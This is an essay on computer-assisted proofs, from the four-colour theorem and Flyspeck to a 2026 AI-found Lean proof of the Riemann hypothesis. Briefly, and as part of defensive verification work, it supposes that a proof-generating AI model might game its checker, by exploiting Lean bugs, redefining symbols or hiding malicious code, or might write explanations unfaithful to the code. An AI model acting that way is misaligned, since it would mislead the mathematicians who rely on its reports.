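In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the theorem changes what mathematicians mean by a proof. *The Crucial Role of Proof* (Womack, 1993) sets out his reasoning. Proofs have three features: they convince mathematicians, mathematicians can survey them, and they can in principle be written out in a formal system. Appel and Haken's proof is convincing, and most mathematicians think that a formal version exists, but nobody has surveyed the reducibility half. Mathematicians believe that half because a computer check succeeded, so they have to trust the people who built the machine and wrote the program. This is the kind of evidence that an experiment gives. Tymoczko concluded that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem known only *a posteriori*, that is, partly through experience.

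An obvious answer is that the computer merely traced out the steps of a formal proof. Tymoczko replied that the computer's report is the only reason to think such a proof exists.

Secco and Pereira complain that Tymoczko uses "survey" loosely, sometimes for taking in a proof as a whole and sometimes for checking every step. They borrow a distinction from O. Bradley Bassler (2006). A proof is *locally* surveyable if a person can check each step, and *globally* surveyable if a person can grasp why the steps together are enough. The four-colour proof is not locally surveyable, but it is arguably globally surveyable, since its plan takes only a paragraph to state.

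Tymoczko illustrated the worry with a story about Mars. Martian mathematicians prove theorems much as people do, until a genius named Simon appears. Simon proves many known results and then new ones, but for some steps he says only that the proof is too long to give and that he has verified it. Other Martians can sometimes reconstruct the missing steps, but not always. They come to trust him anyway, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted justification in their papers. Tymoczko thought that an appeal to a computer has the same form. If people have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians have for trusting Simon, those grounds come from facts about machines rather than from a surveyable proof.

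Simon's successes are the sort of track record that computational reliabilism accepts as evidence, so the Martians are not foolish to trust him. But they have no other evidence, because they cannot examine how he reaches his results. Bondecka-Krzykowska (2004), in *The four-color theorem and its consequences for the philosophy of mathematics*, points out that with a computer, mathematicians can examine the program, run it on different machines, and write another program for the same problem. Appel and Haken's referees used an independent program to check the reducibility half of the proof.

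Another of Tymoczko's examples is harder to answer. Suppose a supercomputer reported a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, with a proof too long and complex for anyone to understand except in outline. Most mathematicians would probably suspect the computer before they gave up arithmetic. If so, they may have trusted the four-colour proof partly because they already expected the theorem to be true.

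### The replies

Paul Teller answered in 1980 that Tymoczko had confused a proof with how it is checked. Someone who cannot follow a good mathematician's complicated proof may worry that it contains a mistake, but that does not make it a different kind of proof. Mathematicians already check their work with pencils and tables of logarithms, and Teller regarded the computer as another such aid.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker, also in 1980, accepted that the computer's evidence was empirical but denied that this was new. They used Tymoczko's own example of a theorem known by reasoning alone, Gauss's result that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. Gauss arranged the numbers in 50 pairs that each add up to 101. Detlefsen and Luker said that even here a person has to rely on the soundness of the method, on having carried it out correctly, and on having reported the result they actually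 got. The two replies are hard to reconcile, since Teller wanted to keep experiment out of mathematics and Detlefsen and Luker found it in every calculation, but none of the three saw the 1976 proof as a break with earlier mathematics.

In the 1990s, Tyler Burge argued that a person is entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless there is reason to doubt it, and that this entitlement does not itself depend on experience. People need their eyes to read a printout, but on this view seeing it is not part of the justification for believing it. A person could therefore know a theorem *a priori*, without relying on experience, by trusting a computer's output. Most philosophers disagree and think that relying on someone's word gives only empirical knowledge. Burge's view is also of limited help to an overseer, whose job is to look for reasons to doubt.

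Dag Prawitz, whom Secco and Pereira discuss, agrees with Tymoczko that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori, but adds that a computer's report of a proof can deserve more trust than a person's. This seems right, and it means that whether the evidence is empirical and how good it is are separate questions, though Tymoczko treated them as one.

Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, denies that computer proofs make mathematics empirical. Extensive calculations had long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis was true, but nobody accepted them as a proof. Those calculations covered only some of infinitely many cases, whereas the four-colour programs checked every case on a finite list, and a mathematical argument shows that the list is complete.

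### A proof that everyone could read

Tymoczko's argument gives surveyability a great deal of weight, but Kempe's proof shows that a surveyable proof can still be wrong. The *American Journal of Mathematics* published it in 1879. It was short enough for any mathematician to read, and according to Quanta Magazine (2023), mathematicians accepted it for over a decade. Percy Heawood pointed out its mistake about countries with five neighbours in 1890. Peter Guthrie Tait had meanwhile produced a second proof, which was also wrong. As Calude explains in *The Journey of the Four Colour Theorem Through Time* (2001), Tait wrongly assumed that every map in a large class has a route along its borders that visits each corner exactly once.

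So people could survey a proof without anyone having done so carefully. Being able to survey it did help once Heawood looked, because he could point to the exact step that failed and save enough of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough. Someone who finds that a long computation has gone wrong may learn much less about where or why.

A computer check also saved mathematicians from an error about the theorem. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto showed that the theorem would follow if a particular configuration, later nicknamed the horseshoe, was reducible in the simple sense. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations with that property, and rumours of a proof spread. Shimamoto asked for a fresh check, and after 26 hours the computer found that the horseshoe did not have the property.

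### What the formal proof settled

In 2004 the proof assistant Coq verified a complete formal version of the Robertson team's proof. Gonthier writes in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that this removed the two weakest links in the earlier proof, which were checking the mathematical arguments by hand and checking by hand that special-purpose programs did what those arguments required.

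The formal proof is about 60,000 lines long, but a sceptic only has to read the definitions carefully. About 30 lines define maps, neighbours and the other notions in the theorem, and about 200 more define the real numbers. If the definition of neighbours included countries that meet only at a corner, for example, the theorem would be false, because a map shaped like a sliced pie would need as many colours as it has slices. Gonthier writes that people can read the remaining lines "for insight or even entertainment" but need not check them.

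The result still depends on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq itself. All are general-purpose and have been tested extensively on other work, so there is little reason to doubt this theorem more than any other that Coq has checked. This does not strictly refute Tymoczko, since physical machines remain part of the evidence. Thomas Hales later led a similar project, Flyspeck, for a disputed proof about packing spheres.

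Some philosophers use this success to make a further reply to Tymoczko, in which they distinguish searching for a proof from checking it. The search may involve any amount of complicated software, but if it ends in a formal proof that a small, general-purpose checker accepts, nobody has to trust the software that found it. In their view, this provides the same kind of justification as a proof on paper. The distinction is useful well beyond mathematics, because it lets an overseer accept an output from a source that nobody understands, provided that somebody can check the output itself.

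Gonthier took the list of 633 configurations as given. The formal proof therefore left open why a list of that kind exists at all.

### What mathematicians missed

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof", as well as knowledge that the theorem is true. He thought it had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof.

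Many complaints fit this reading. Paul Halmos said that mathematicians learn nothing from the proof. Ian Stewart wrote that it makes the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence", because it shows that an unavoidable set of reducible configurations exists but not why. Thomas co-wrote the 1997 proof, but a year later his *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* still described the theorem as "not yet fully understood".

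Thurston's reading does not fit everyone. Calude quotes the Fields medallist Pierre Deligne as saying he does not believe in proofs done by computer, and Robertson's team had real doubts about the part of Appel and Haken's proof that was done by hand. But events since 2004 support Thurston's reading. The formal proof removed nearly every reason for doubt, yet mathematicians kept looking for a proof they could follow.

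The proof's critics may have been asking too much of it. Secco and Pereira report that the mathematician Edward Swart, who was himself close to a proof in 1976, argued that if this proof fails to explain its theorem, so does every proof by cases. He may be right, but that doesn't show that this proof explains the theorem. A reader can hold four cases in mind and notice what they have in common, but can't do that with as many cases as the computer checked.

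### Newer proofs

*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves a considerably stronger result than the original theorem. Earlier proofs show that every map has at least one place where one can simplify the map and continue, either a reducible configuration or a certain kind of short ring. The new proof shows that every map has many such places, all separate from one another, and that their number grows in proportion to the size of the map. This makes it possible to colour a map of $n$ countries in time that grows like $n \log n$, whereas the method of Robertson's team takes time that grows like $n^2$.

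This partly answers Stewart, because finding a place to simplify in every map looks less like a coincidence if such places turn up almost everywhere. But the new proof needs 8,202 configurations and must handle more than $2^{100}$ possible neighbourhoods, which its programs sort into groups. The check takes a couple of hours on a machine with 256 processor cores. Inoue and colleagues intend people to read and understand everything except the running of the programs, and they say that no human needs to look at the configurations. They also state that every correct proof of the theorem uses a computer, and this was still true in October 2026.

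*A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) aims at a proof without computers. It uses tools from gauge theory, an area of geometry with roots in physics, and does not use Kempe swaps. It covers only the Birkhoff diamond, which people could already prove reducible by hand, and leaves the other 632 configurations on the 1997 list for later.

Of the seven tests, the four-colour proof passes verification, though by machine rather than by reading. It also passes rebuilding, because Robertson's team gave up on the details of the old proof and used its general method to build their own. Prediction went better than one might expect. According to Wilson, Heesch could look at a configuration and say whether it was reducible with at least 80 per cent accuracy. He also identified three features that seem to prevent reducibility, which Appel and Haken used to decide which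 configurations to test. There was also some teaching, since their program combined the tricks they had given it into strategies they would not have tried, and they wrote that it "began to teach us things about how to proceed".

The other tests give weaker results. People can answer what-if questions about the four-neighbour argument, but for a configuration with a ring of 14 they would usually have to run the program again. The outline of the proof is short, but nobody can expand it into the full proof unaided. Moore's map shows that the method fails if it uses only configurations with rings of 11 or fewer, but no one has explained why 14 is enough.

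## The Kepler conjecture, from exhausted referees to a formal proof

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than a grocer's stack of oranges, in which each ball rests in a hollow between balls of the layer below. The stack fills $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Like the proof of the four-colour theorem, it depended on computers, but it was much larger. A team of mathematicians spent years trying to certify it.

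### Making an infinite problem finite

A packing contains infinitely many balls, and its density is a limit over larger and larger regions. In the introduction to *The Kepler Conjecture* (Hales and Ferguson, 2011), the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias explains why this makes the problem hard. Removing every ball from a region of any finite size leaves the limit unchanged. Infinitely many packings also tie for the best density, because each new layer of balls can sit in either of two sets of hollows in the layer below.

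The usual strategy is to prove something stronger about the space around each ball. The simplest version gives each ball its *Voronoi cell*, the part of space closer to its centre than to any other centre. In the orange stack every ball fills 74.05 per cent of its cell, so the conjecture would follow if no ball in any packing could fill more. But a ball touched by twelve others at the corners of a regular icosahedron fills about 75.47 per cent. Cells of that shape cannot fill space alone, so there must be wasted space nearby, and a successful inequality has to assign some of it to the tight cell. László Fejes Tóth proposed an inequality of this kind in 1953 and later suggested using computers. It has finitely many variables, but around 40 balls with three coordinates each give about 120, too many for any general method.

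Hales and Ferguson designed a rule for dividing up space that was inelegant but kept the computations manageable. The rule took 49 pages to state. They then assumed that some cluster of balls beats the bound and used three sets of computer calculations to derive a contradiction.

The first concerns the cluster's general shape. Hales drew it as a graph, with a node for each nearby ball and lines between balls that are close together. The graph of any counterexample must satisfy a long list of conditions, and Hales called graphs that satisfy them *tame*. A computer search listed 5,128 graphs that included every tame one.

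Another computer program tried to rule out these graphs one at a time. The distances and angles in a cluster obey nonlinear conditions, which are hard to solve, so the program replaced them with weaker linear ones. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give a toy example. Suppose $x + x^2 \le 3$ and $x \ge 2$. If we write $y$ for $x^2$ and keep only the fact that $y \ge 4$, the first condition becomes $x + y \le 3$. But $x + y$ is at least 6, so no such $x$ exists. The original proof needed about 100,000 of these linear problems, called *linear programs*. When one failed to rule out a graph, the computer split the problem into cases and tried again.

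The remaining calculations prove about a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most with up to six variables because a tetrahedron has six edges. The programs calculated with whole intervals, because an inequality that holds at many sample points might still fail between them. For example, suppose we want to prove that $x$ is greater than $\arctan x$ for every $x$ from 1 to 2. Over that range $\arctan x$ lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so $x - \arctan x$ lies between −0.11 and 1.22, which does not rule out a negative value. But if we cut the range in half, $\arctan x$ is at most 0.99 on the first half and 1.11 on the second, so the difference is at least 0.01 on the first and 0.39 on the second. The inequalities in the proof can require a huge number of such cuts.

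### What twelve referees could establish

Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals of Mathematics*, asked Hales to submit the proof and assigned it to twelve referees, where most journals use one to three. He had reason to be careful, because Wu-Yi Hsiang had published a proof in 1993 and Hales himself had found counterexamples to parts of it. Gábor Fejes Tóth, László's son, led the referees, who did most of their work in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University in Budapest.

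The referees had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, later counted more than 50,000 lines of code by Hales and 137,000 by Ferguson, although Ferguson's included a lot of copying. The Robertson team's program for the four-colour theorem had fewer than 3,000 lines. Some calculations cited in the text were hard to find in the code, and the programmers had often sped up their programs without leaving a comment to explain how.

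The referees could not read all of this. They reconstructed the reasoning behind each step, studied the assumptions built into the programs, and checked selected claims in detail. Every claim they checked was essentially correct. In July 2002 Fejes Tóth reported that they were 99 per cent certain the proof was sound but could not certify it. MacPherson wrote to Hales that they would not be able to certify it in the future either, "because they have run out of energy". He wondered whether a clearer manuscript might have led to a definite answer. Hales and Ferguson had not wanted to spend another year rewriting it.

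The 99 per cent was an informed impression, since nobody had a collection of similar proofs from which to calculate a success rate. Checking a sample is also less reliable for this proof than for factory goods. If an inspector tests fifty bolts from a factory and all of them hold, the rest are probably good too. But the foreword to the published proof describes its inequalities as "having little internal structure", so confirming one gives little reason to trust the next, and a single false one could invalidate the proof.

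The editors at first planned to print a warning that parts of the paper had proved impossible to check. When the proof came out, they issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, which said that the computer part "may not be checked line-by-line" and that referees would examine how the authors had guarded against errors. Referees would therefore rely partly on the authors' precautions. The *Annals* published an abridged version in 2005. *Discrete & Computational Geometry* published the detailed proof as a series of six papers in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales and Ferguson submitted it.

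### Rewriting the proof for a machine

Hales had already decided not to depend on referees. In January 2003 he announced a project to produce a formal proof, called Flyspeck, an expansion of the initials FPK. Hales (2024) says in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the project grew out of his frustration with the delay, but also his belief that formal proof would become important. An international team finished the proof in August 2014, after about 20 work-years, and published the official account in 2017.

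The 1998 proof had to be reworked before it could be entered into a proof assistant. In 2004 the team began to rewrite the programs, which relied on the processor's approximate arithmetic and changed its rounding settings in at least 400 places. The text was even more trouble, growing to nearly 600 pages as Hales filled in details, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a much simpler way to divide up space. Hales adopted it and wrote a new version of the proof, the *blueprint*, which the team revised as they formalized it. The new text was much shorter, but the proof had more cases and longer calculations.

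The team used the proof assistant HOL Light for everything except the list of graphs, which they checked in Isabelle, another proof assistant. The proof scripts total about half a million lines.

| Part of the proof | Original | Formal version | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | about 250 pages | about 300 pages | about 5 hours |
| Graphs to rule out | 5,128 | 18,762 | less than a day |
| Linear programs | about 100,000 | 43,078 | about 15 hours |
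| Nonlinear inequalities | about 1,000 | nearly 1,000, cut into more than 23,000 | about 5,000 processor-hours |

Along the way they corrected hundreds of small errors and one significant gap. The original proof assumed, without a complete argument, that certain regions could be treated as simple polygons. Hales and colleagues supplied the missing argument in their 2009 revision. The program that listed the graphs also had a bug, and the referees had given that program only "a passing glance". The original calculation happened not to run the faulty code, but an early draft of the blueprint depended on it and missed two graphs as a result.

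The referees were therefore right about the theorem, but they had overlooked a gap in the proof. The formal proof does not certify the 1998 proof, because the two differ so much that Hales and colleagues say they cannot assert that the original is free of errors.

### What still has to be trusted

Someone who accepts the formal proof has to make sure that it proves the right statement. With balls of radius 1, a packing is a set $V$ of centres that are at least 2 apart. The theorem says that for every packing there is a number $c$ such that, for every $r \ge 1$,

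$$|V \cap B(0,r)| \le \frac{\pi r^3}{\sqrt{18}} + c\,r^2$$

The left side is the number of centres inside a container of radius $r$. The container has $r^3$ times the volume of one ball, so dividing by $r^3$ gives the density, apart from balls that straddle the container's edge. The last term becomes $c/r$, which approaches zero as the container grows. A mathematician can check that this is Kepler's conjecture without knowing what a tame graph is.

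They also have to trust the proof assistant. Every deduction in HOL Light goes through its *kernel*, a few hundred lines of code with ten rules of inference and three axioms. Specialists have examined it closely. Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* points out that a proof checker is far simpler than the proof. Mark Adams also exported the main part of the proof and replayed it in a separate system, HOL Zero.

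The proof is more vulnerable where its parts join. HOL Light cannot read Isabelle's proof about the graphs, so the team translated the statement of the result by hand and entered it in HOL Light as an assumption. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". The team checked the long list of inequalities in many separate HOL Light sessions and used a modified version of the program to combine them. Isabelle ran the search for graphs as compiled code instead of deducing every step.

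Hardware faults are less of a worry. After the inequalities were first checked on Microsoft's cloud, a second check at Radboud University took 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results, which would be unlikely if random faults had affected either run. Deliberate fraud is harder to exclude. Adams argues that an auditor should assume malicious intent and not be reassured because an innocent mistake is improbable. This is good advice for any proof found by a program that was rewarded in training for getting proofs accepted.

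In exchange, nobody has to trust the original code, or even the software that solved the linear programs. Suppose a cluster of balls would require $x - 1.42y \le 3.15$, $x + y \le 6$ and $x \ge 5$. If we multiply the second condition by 1.42 and add it to the first, $y$ disappears and we get $2.42x \le 11.67$. Then $x$ is less than 4.83, which contradicts $x \ge 5$, so the cluster is impossible. The outside software only has to supply the number 1.42, and HOL Light does the addition itself. A bad number would fail to produce a contradiction, which could waste time but not lead to a false theorem.

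### Whether formalizing the proof explained anything

Preparing the proof for HOL Light led to a better proof, although no one learned from HOL Light why the orange stack is best. Hales recalls asking himself each week whether to formalize the existing argument or improve it, and until shortly before the end, improving it was always the better choice.

The centre of the new proof is an inequality that fits on one line. Take a ball and look at the others whose centres are at a distance $t$ of at most 2.52 from its own. Give each of them a weight that falls steadily from 1, if it touches the ball, to 0 at distance 2.52. The weights never add up to more than 12:

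$$\sum f(t) \le 12, \qquad f(t) = \frac{2.52 - t}{0.52}$$

In the orange stack, each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are 2.83 away, so the sum is exactly 12. The inequality also implies the much older result that at most twelve balls can touch another of the same size. The inequality is far easier to grasp than a 49-page rule, but getting from it to the density of a whole packing takes further inequalities.

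According to *Dense sphere packings* (2015), a review of the book containing the blueprint, Hales also used the new approach to solve other problems. He proved that if every ball in a packing touches twelve others, the packing must consist of hexagonal layers, and he proved a conjecture about which Voronoi cell has the smallest surface area. People who can apply a proof's ideas to new problems have learned more from it than that its conclusion is true.

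However, the part that people read became clearer partly because Hales handed more of the work to the computer. In the original proof, he and Ferguson had used machine calculation only for what they could not reasonably do by hand. The blueprint dropped that restriction, and the list of graphs, which an earlier stage of Flyspeck had cut to 2,771, grew to 18,762. The blueprint also uses a completely different collection of nonlinear inequalities than the 1998 proof, and Hales thinks that much better collections are possible. It is hard to see what anyone could learn from a single member of a list that could easily have been different.

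The formal proof passes the test of verification, and the blueprint shows that people could rebuild the argument on the same general plan. The proof does about as well as the four-colour proof on compression and on what-if questions. People can answer what-if questions about the geometry, such as why plain Voronoi cells fail, but not about most of the inequalities. In 2015 they also had little idea how far the method extends, because nobody knew whether a local inequality good enough to settle the problem exists in any dimension above three.

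### Viazovska's proof in eight dimensions

Maryna Viazovska solved the same problem in eight dimensions in 2016 with a short proof. The densest packing places the balls on a very symmetrical grid of points called the $E_8$ lattice and fills $\pi^4/384$ of the space, or about 25 per cent.

The proof builds on a theorem that Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies published in 2003. Suppose the centres are at least 1 apart, and we can find a suitably smooth function $f$ that is never positive at distances of 1 or more from the origin and whose Fourier transform $\hat f$ is never negative. Then no packing has a density greater than

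$$\frac{f(0)}{\hat f(0)} \times \text{the volume of a ball of radius } \tfrac12$$

When the centres form a lattice, the proof takes only a few lines. By Poisson summation, a standard identity, the sum of $f$ over the lattice equals the sum of $\hat f$ over a related lattice, divided by the volume $v$ of space per ball. Every term on the left except $f(0)$ is zero or negative, and no term on the right is negative. Therefore $f(0) \ge \hat f(0)/v$, and multiplying by the volume of a ball gives the bound.

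The hard part is finding a function whose bound exactly matches the density of $E_8$. By the argument above, there can be no slack, so $f$ must be zero at every lattice point except the origin. Viazovska constructed such a function from modular forms, which are highly symmetrical functions used in number theory. *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for its two parts, each of which contains the factor $\sin^2(\pi |x|^2/2)$. A reader can see from this factor why the function suits $E_8$, because the factor is zero whenever $|x|^2$ is even, and in the usual scaling the squared distances between points of $E_8$ are all even.

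*The entrywise calculus and dimension-free positivity preservers* (2025) recounts that other mathematicians quickly understood the proof, and that within a week Viazovska and four colleagues had found a similar function for 24 dimensions. This is strong evidence of understanding, but the comparison is a little unfair to Hales, because three-dimensional space has infinitely many best packings and there may be no short proof for it.

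Formal proofs have become much easier to produce since Flyspeck. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) presents a formal proof of that theorem about three-dimensional shapes and mentions one of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026. Some researchers now publish a machine check with a new proof. *The Sphere Packing Problem in Dimension 4 and the Twenty-Four-Cell Conjecture* (2026) cuts a range of possibilities into boxes, as Hales and Ferguson did, and checks them once in Python and again in Lean with exact arithmetic. The Lean check covers 421,881 boxes, but it takes some tables of bounds from outside Lean and relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

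Viazovska's proof now has a formal version too. She and Sidharth Hariharan started the project in March 2024. The logician Jeremy Avigad remarked that the proof's correctness "was never in doubt", but the participants wanted to understand it better and to build libraries for later work. In February 2026 Gauss, an AI model made by the company Math, Inc., completed the formal proof in five days, starting from definitions, partial proofs and a detailed plan that people had written. The code grew from about 20,000 lines to 80,000, and a later clean-up reduced it to 60,000. Hariharan and colleagues found the clean-up harder than generating the proof. Some of Gauss's proofs were hundreds of lines long, and it had also proved that 4 = 2 + 2. In April 2026 they were still investigating how closely its code follows the argument they had planned.

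## The Riemann hypothesis proof of 2026, checked before it was explained

Mathematicians established within a day that the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, and only then began trying to find out how it works. Hales, by contrast, understood his proof of the Kepler conjecture years before a proof assistant confirmed it.

### What the hypothesis says about primes

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For any number $s$ greater than 1, this is the sum on the left:

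$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \dots = \frac{1}{1-2^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1-3^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1-5^{-s}} \times \dots$$

At $s = 2$, for example, the zeta function is about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered the product on the right, which has one factor for each prime. Dunn (2026) explains why the two sides are equal in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. The factor for 2 accounts for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the factor for 3 accounts for 1, 3, 9 and so on. Multiplying them gives every number built from 2s and 3s exactly once. With a factor for every prime, the product accounts for every positive whole number, so the zeta function carries information about how the primes are distributed.

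Bernhard Riemann studied the function for complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. Riemann's hypothesis, which he proposed in 1859, is that every other zero has a real part of exactly ½.

Each of these other zeros adds a wave to the count of primes up to $x$, and the wave's height grows roughly like $x^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the zero's real part. At a trillion, the height is on the order of a million for a zero with $\beta = 0.5$, but it would be on the order of 63 billion for one with $\beta = 0.9$. The zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so they cannot all have real parts below ½. The hypothesis therefore gives the best possible limit on how far the count can stray from its expected value, as Maier (2026) writes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.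 The *generalized* hypothesis makes the same claim for Dirichlet $L$-functions, which describe primes that leave a given remainder, such as those ending in 7.

Both hypotheses are now theorems.

### What Alpöge released

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note on his website with a proof he had found using the company's AI model, Claude. The proof consisted entirely of Lean code. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Reading one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day, a person would need more than sixteen years to finish.

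Alpöge did not publish a readable paper. He wrote that the text version ran to more than 250,000 pages and would be inappropriate to post. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and that the real length was 60,000 pages. Another problem was that the text spelled out obvious facts. In *167年难题迎来形式化验证 人类能否真正读懂它* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026), the mathematician Artan Sheshmani mentions that it began by explaining that a number other than ½ must be larger or smaller than ½.

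Alpöge had worked with Claude for months and chose the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted he had little mastery of one of the subjects the proof relies on most. Mathematicians can ask him what he was trying to do, but he cannot yet explain the whole argument.

### How mathematicians certified the proof in a day

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, used them as criteria. Their joint statement on the Lean community blog describes how the proof met each one.

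The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a definition of it, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit this proof.

The code also has to compile, meaning Lean can process every file without an error. Dozens of people reported that it did, and their computers all produced the same exported copy of the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT was the first to report this, shortly before noon on the day of the announcement.

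The code also has to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself, not a statement that only looks like it. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, explains that a Lean programmer can redefine a symbol so that a famous theorem becomes trivially true. To rule this out, the community put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

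Lastly, the proof has to be valid and not exploit a bug in Lean. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. All the checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered with them. The community followed Mark Adams's advice about Flyspeck, that an auditor should assume malicious intent.

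The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked the proof separately at the University of Waterloo. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. The code's five main theorems use no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. An independent kernel called nanoda checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that these five depend on and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, so Anthropic's software helped check Anthropic's proof. But he published his scripts, and other people got the same result on their own machines.

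To reach this verdict, people had to understand the zeta function well enough to recognise the hypothesis in Lean's notation. The five theorems occupy two files, and nobody had to read the other 175,185 files. Mathematicians had verified the proof even though no person could read and follow all of it, and they could be more confident in it than the referees of the Kepler conjecture, who had spent years reading, could be in theirs.

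### A human manuscript with reported problems

On the same day, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. The draft proposes a different proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been studying it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far.

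About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the draft, found with the help of AI models. This was still the situation when Torres (2026) summarised the week's events in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* on 23 November. The reports alone do not show that the proof fails. Many number theorists were withholding judgment anyway, because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed.

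Mathematicians were thus much less certain of an argument that an expert had spent months reading than of one that nobody had read. If Masullo's proof is correct or can be repaired, it may explain why the hypothesis is true before anyone can follow Alpöge's proof, but it would not explain how Alpöge's proof works.

### Attempts to read the proof

People started by mapping the proof. The online map of the code shows each file as a rectangle and estimates its area of mathematics from the names it uses. Those estimates agree with a language model's reading of the file only about half the time. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, compares five formal proofs and sorts their steps into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof's steps span 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between steps connect different fields. Both figures are the highest of the five proofs, which include one of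 Fermat's Last Theorem. Zador is not a mathematician and generated the map automatically from file names and similar clues, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Like a table of contents, such maps are useful for deciding where to look.

A much shorter proof appeared on 25 November. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, rewrote the code in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein and others ran the checks again, and it passed. Most of the original must therefore have been unnecessary, as Alpöge had suspected. Sernau also published an edition meant for reading, which has about 300,000 lines, so the shortest version is evidently not the easiest to follow. The compression test requires a person to unpack the proof unaided, and nobody could do that with 76,000 lines of code.

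Rubinstein has come closest to explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November he and three AI systems, including Claude, had written a 265-page guide to the proof for the zeta function. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves using published theorems, and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers. It reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but proves none of them outright, so it does not prove the inequality itself. It also works through the simplest case in full.

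The thirteen hypotheses mark where a reader of the guide still has to rely on the Lean code. They replace the general statement that nobody understands the proof with a list of things to explain, and they don't cast doubt on the theorem.

A guide of this kind could also be wrong about the proof it describes. Torres summarises a paper on a different result, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which came as a written argument with a Lean proof. In that paper, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the written argument and the Lean proof do not correspond, so checking the Lean proof did not establish whether the written argument was right. If an AI model helps to write an explanation of Alpöge's proof, that explanation could also fail to match the code, unless somebody compares them step by step. In section 2's terms, it might reach the right conclusion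 without being faithful to how the code reaches it.

Eleven days after the announcement, mathematicians were already explaining the proof to one another in the usual way. On 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne talk about it. Thorne is an expert on the links between Galois representations and automorphic forms, which the proof uses heavily.

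### What people know of the main idea

The easier half of the argument is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide that divides the proof into 14 components, starts from a sum over prime powers:

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y\log y + (1+\gamma)\,y$$

Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\log p$ if $n$ is a power of the prime $p$, and zero otherwise, and $\gamma$ is about 0.577. The last two terms remove what the primes contribute on average, which leaves the irregular part. Up to $y = 10$ the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Their terms add up to about 9.114, and $G(10)$ is about 1.861.

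If the Riemann hypothesis is true, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of 1.838, apart from a correction that soon becomes negligible. At $y = 10$ this allows a deviation of up to 0.146, and the actual deviation is 0.023. But a zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave to $G$ that grows like $y^{0.6}$ and eventually goes far outside this range.

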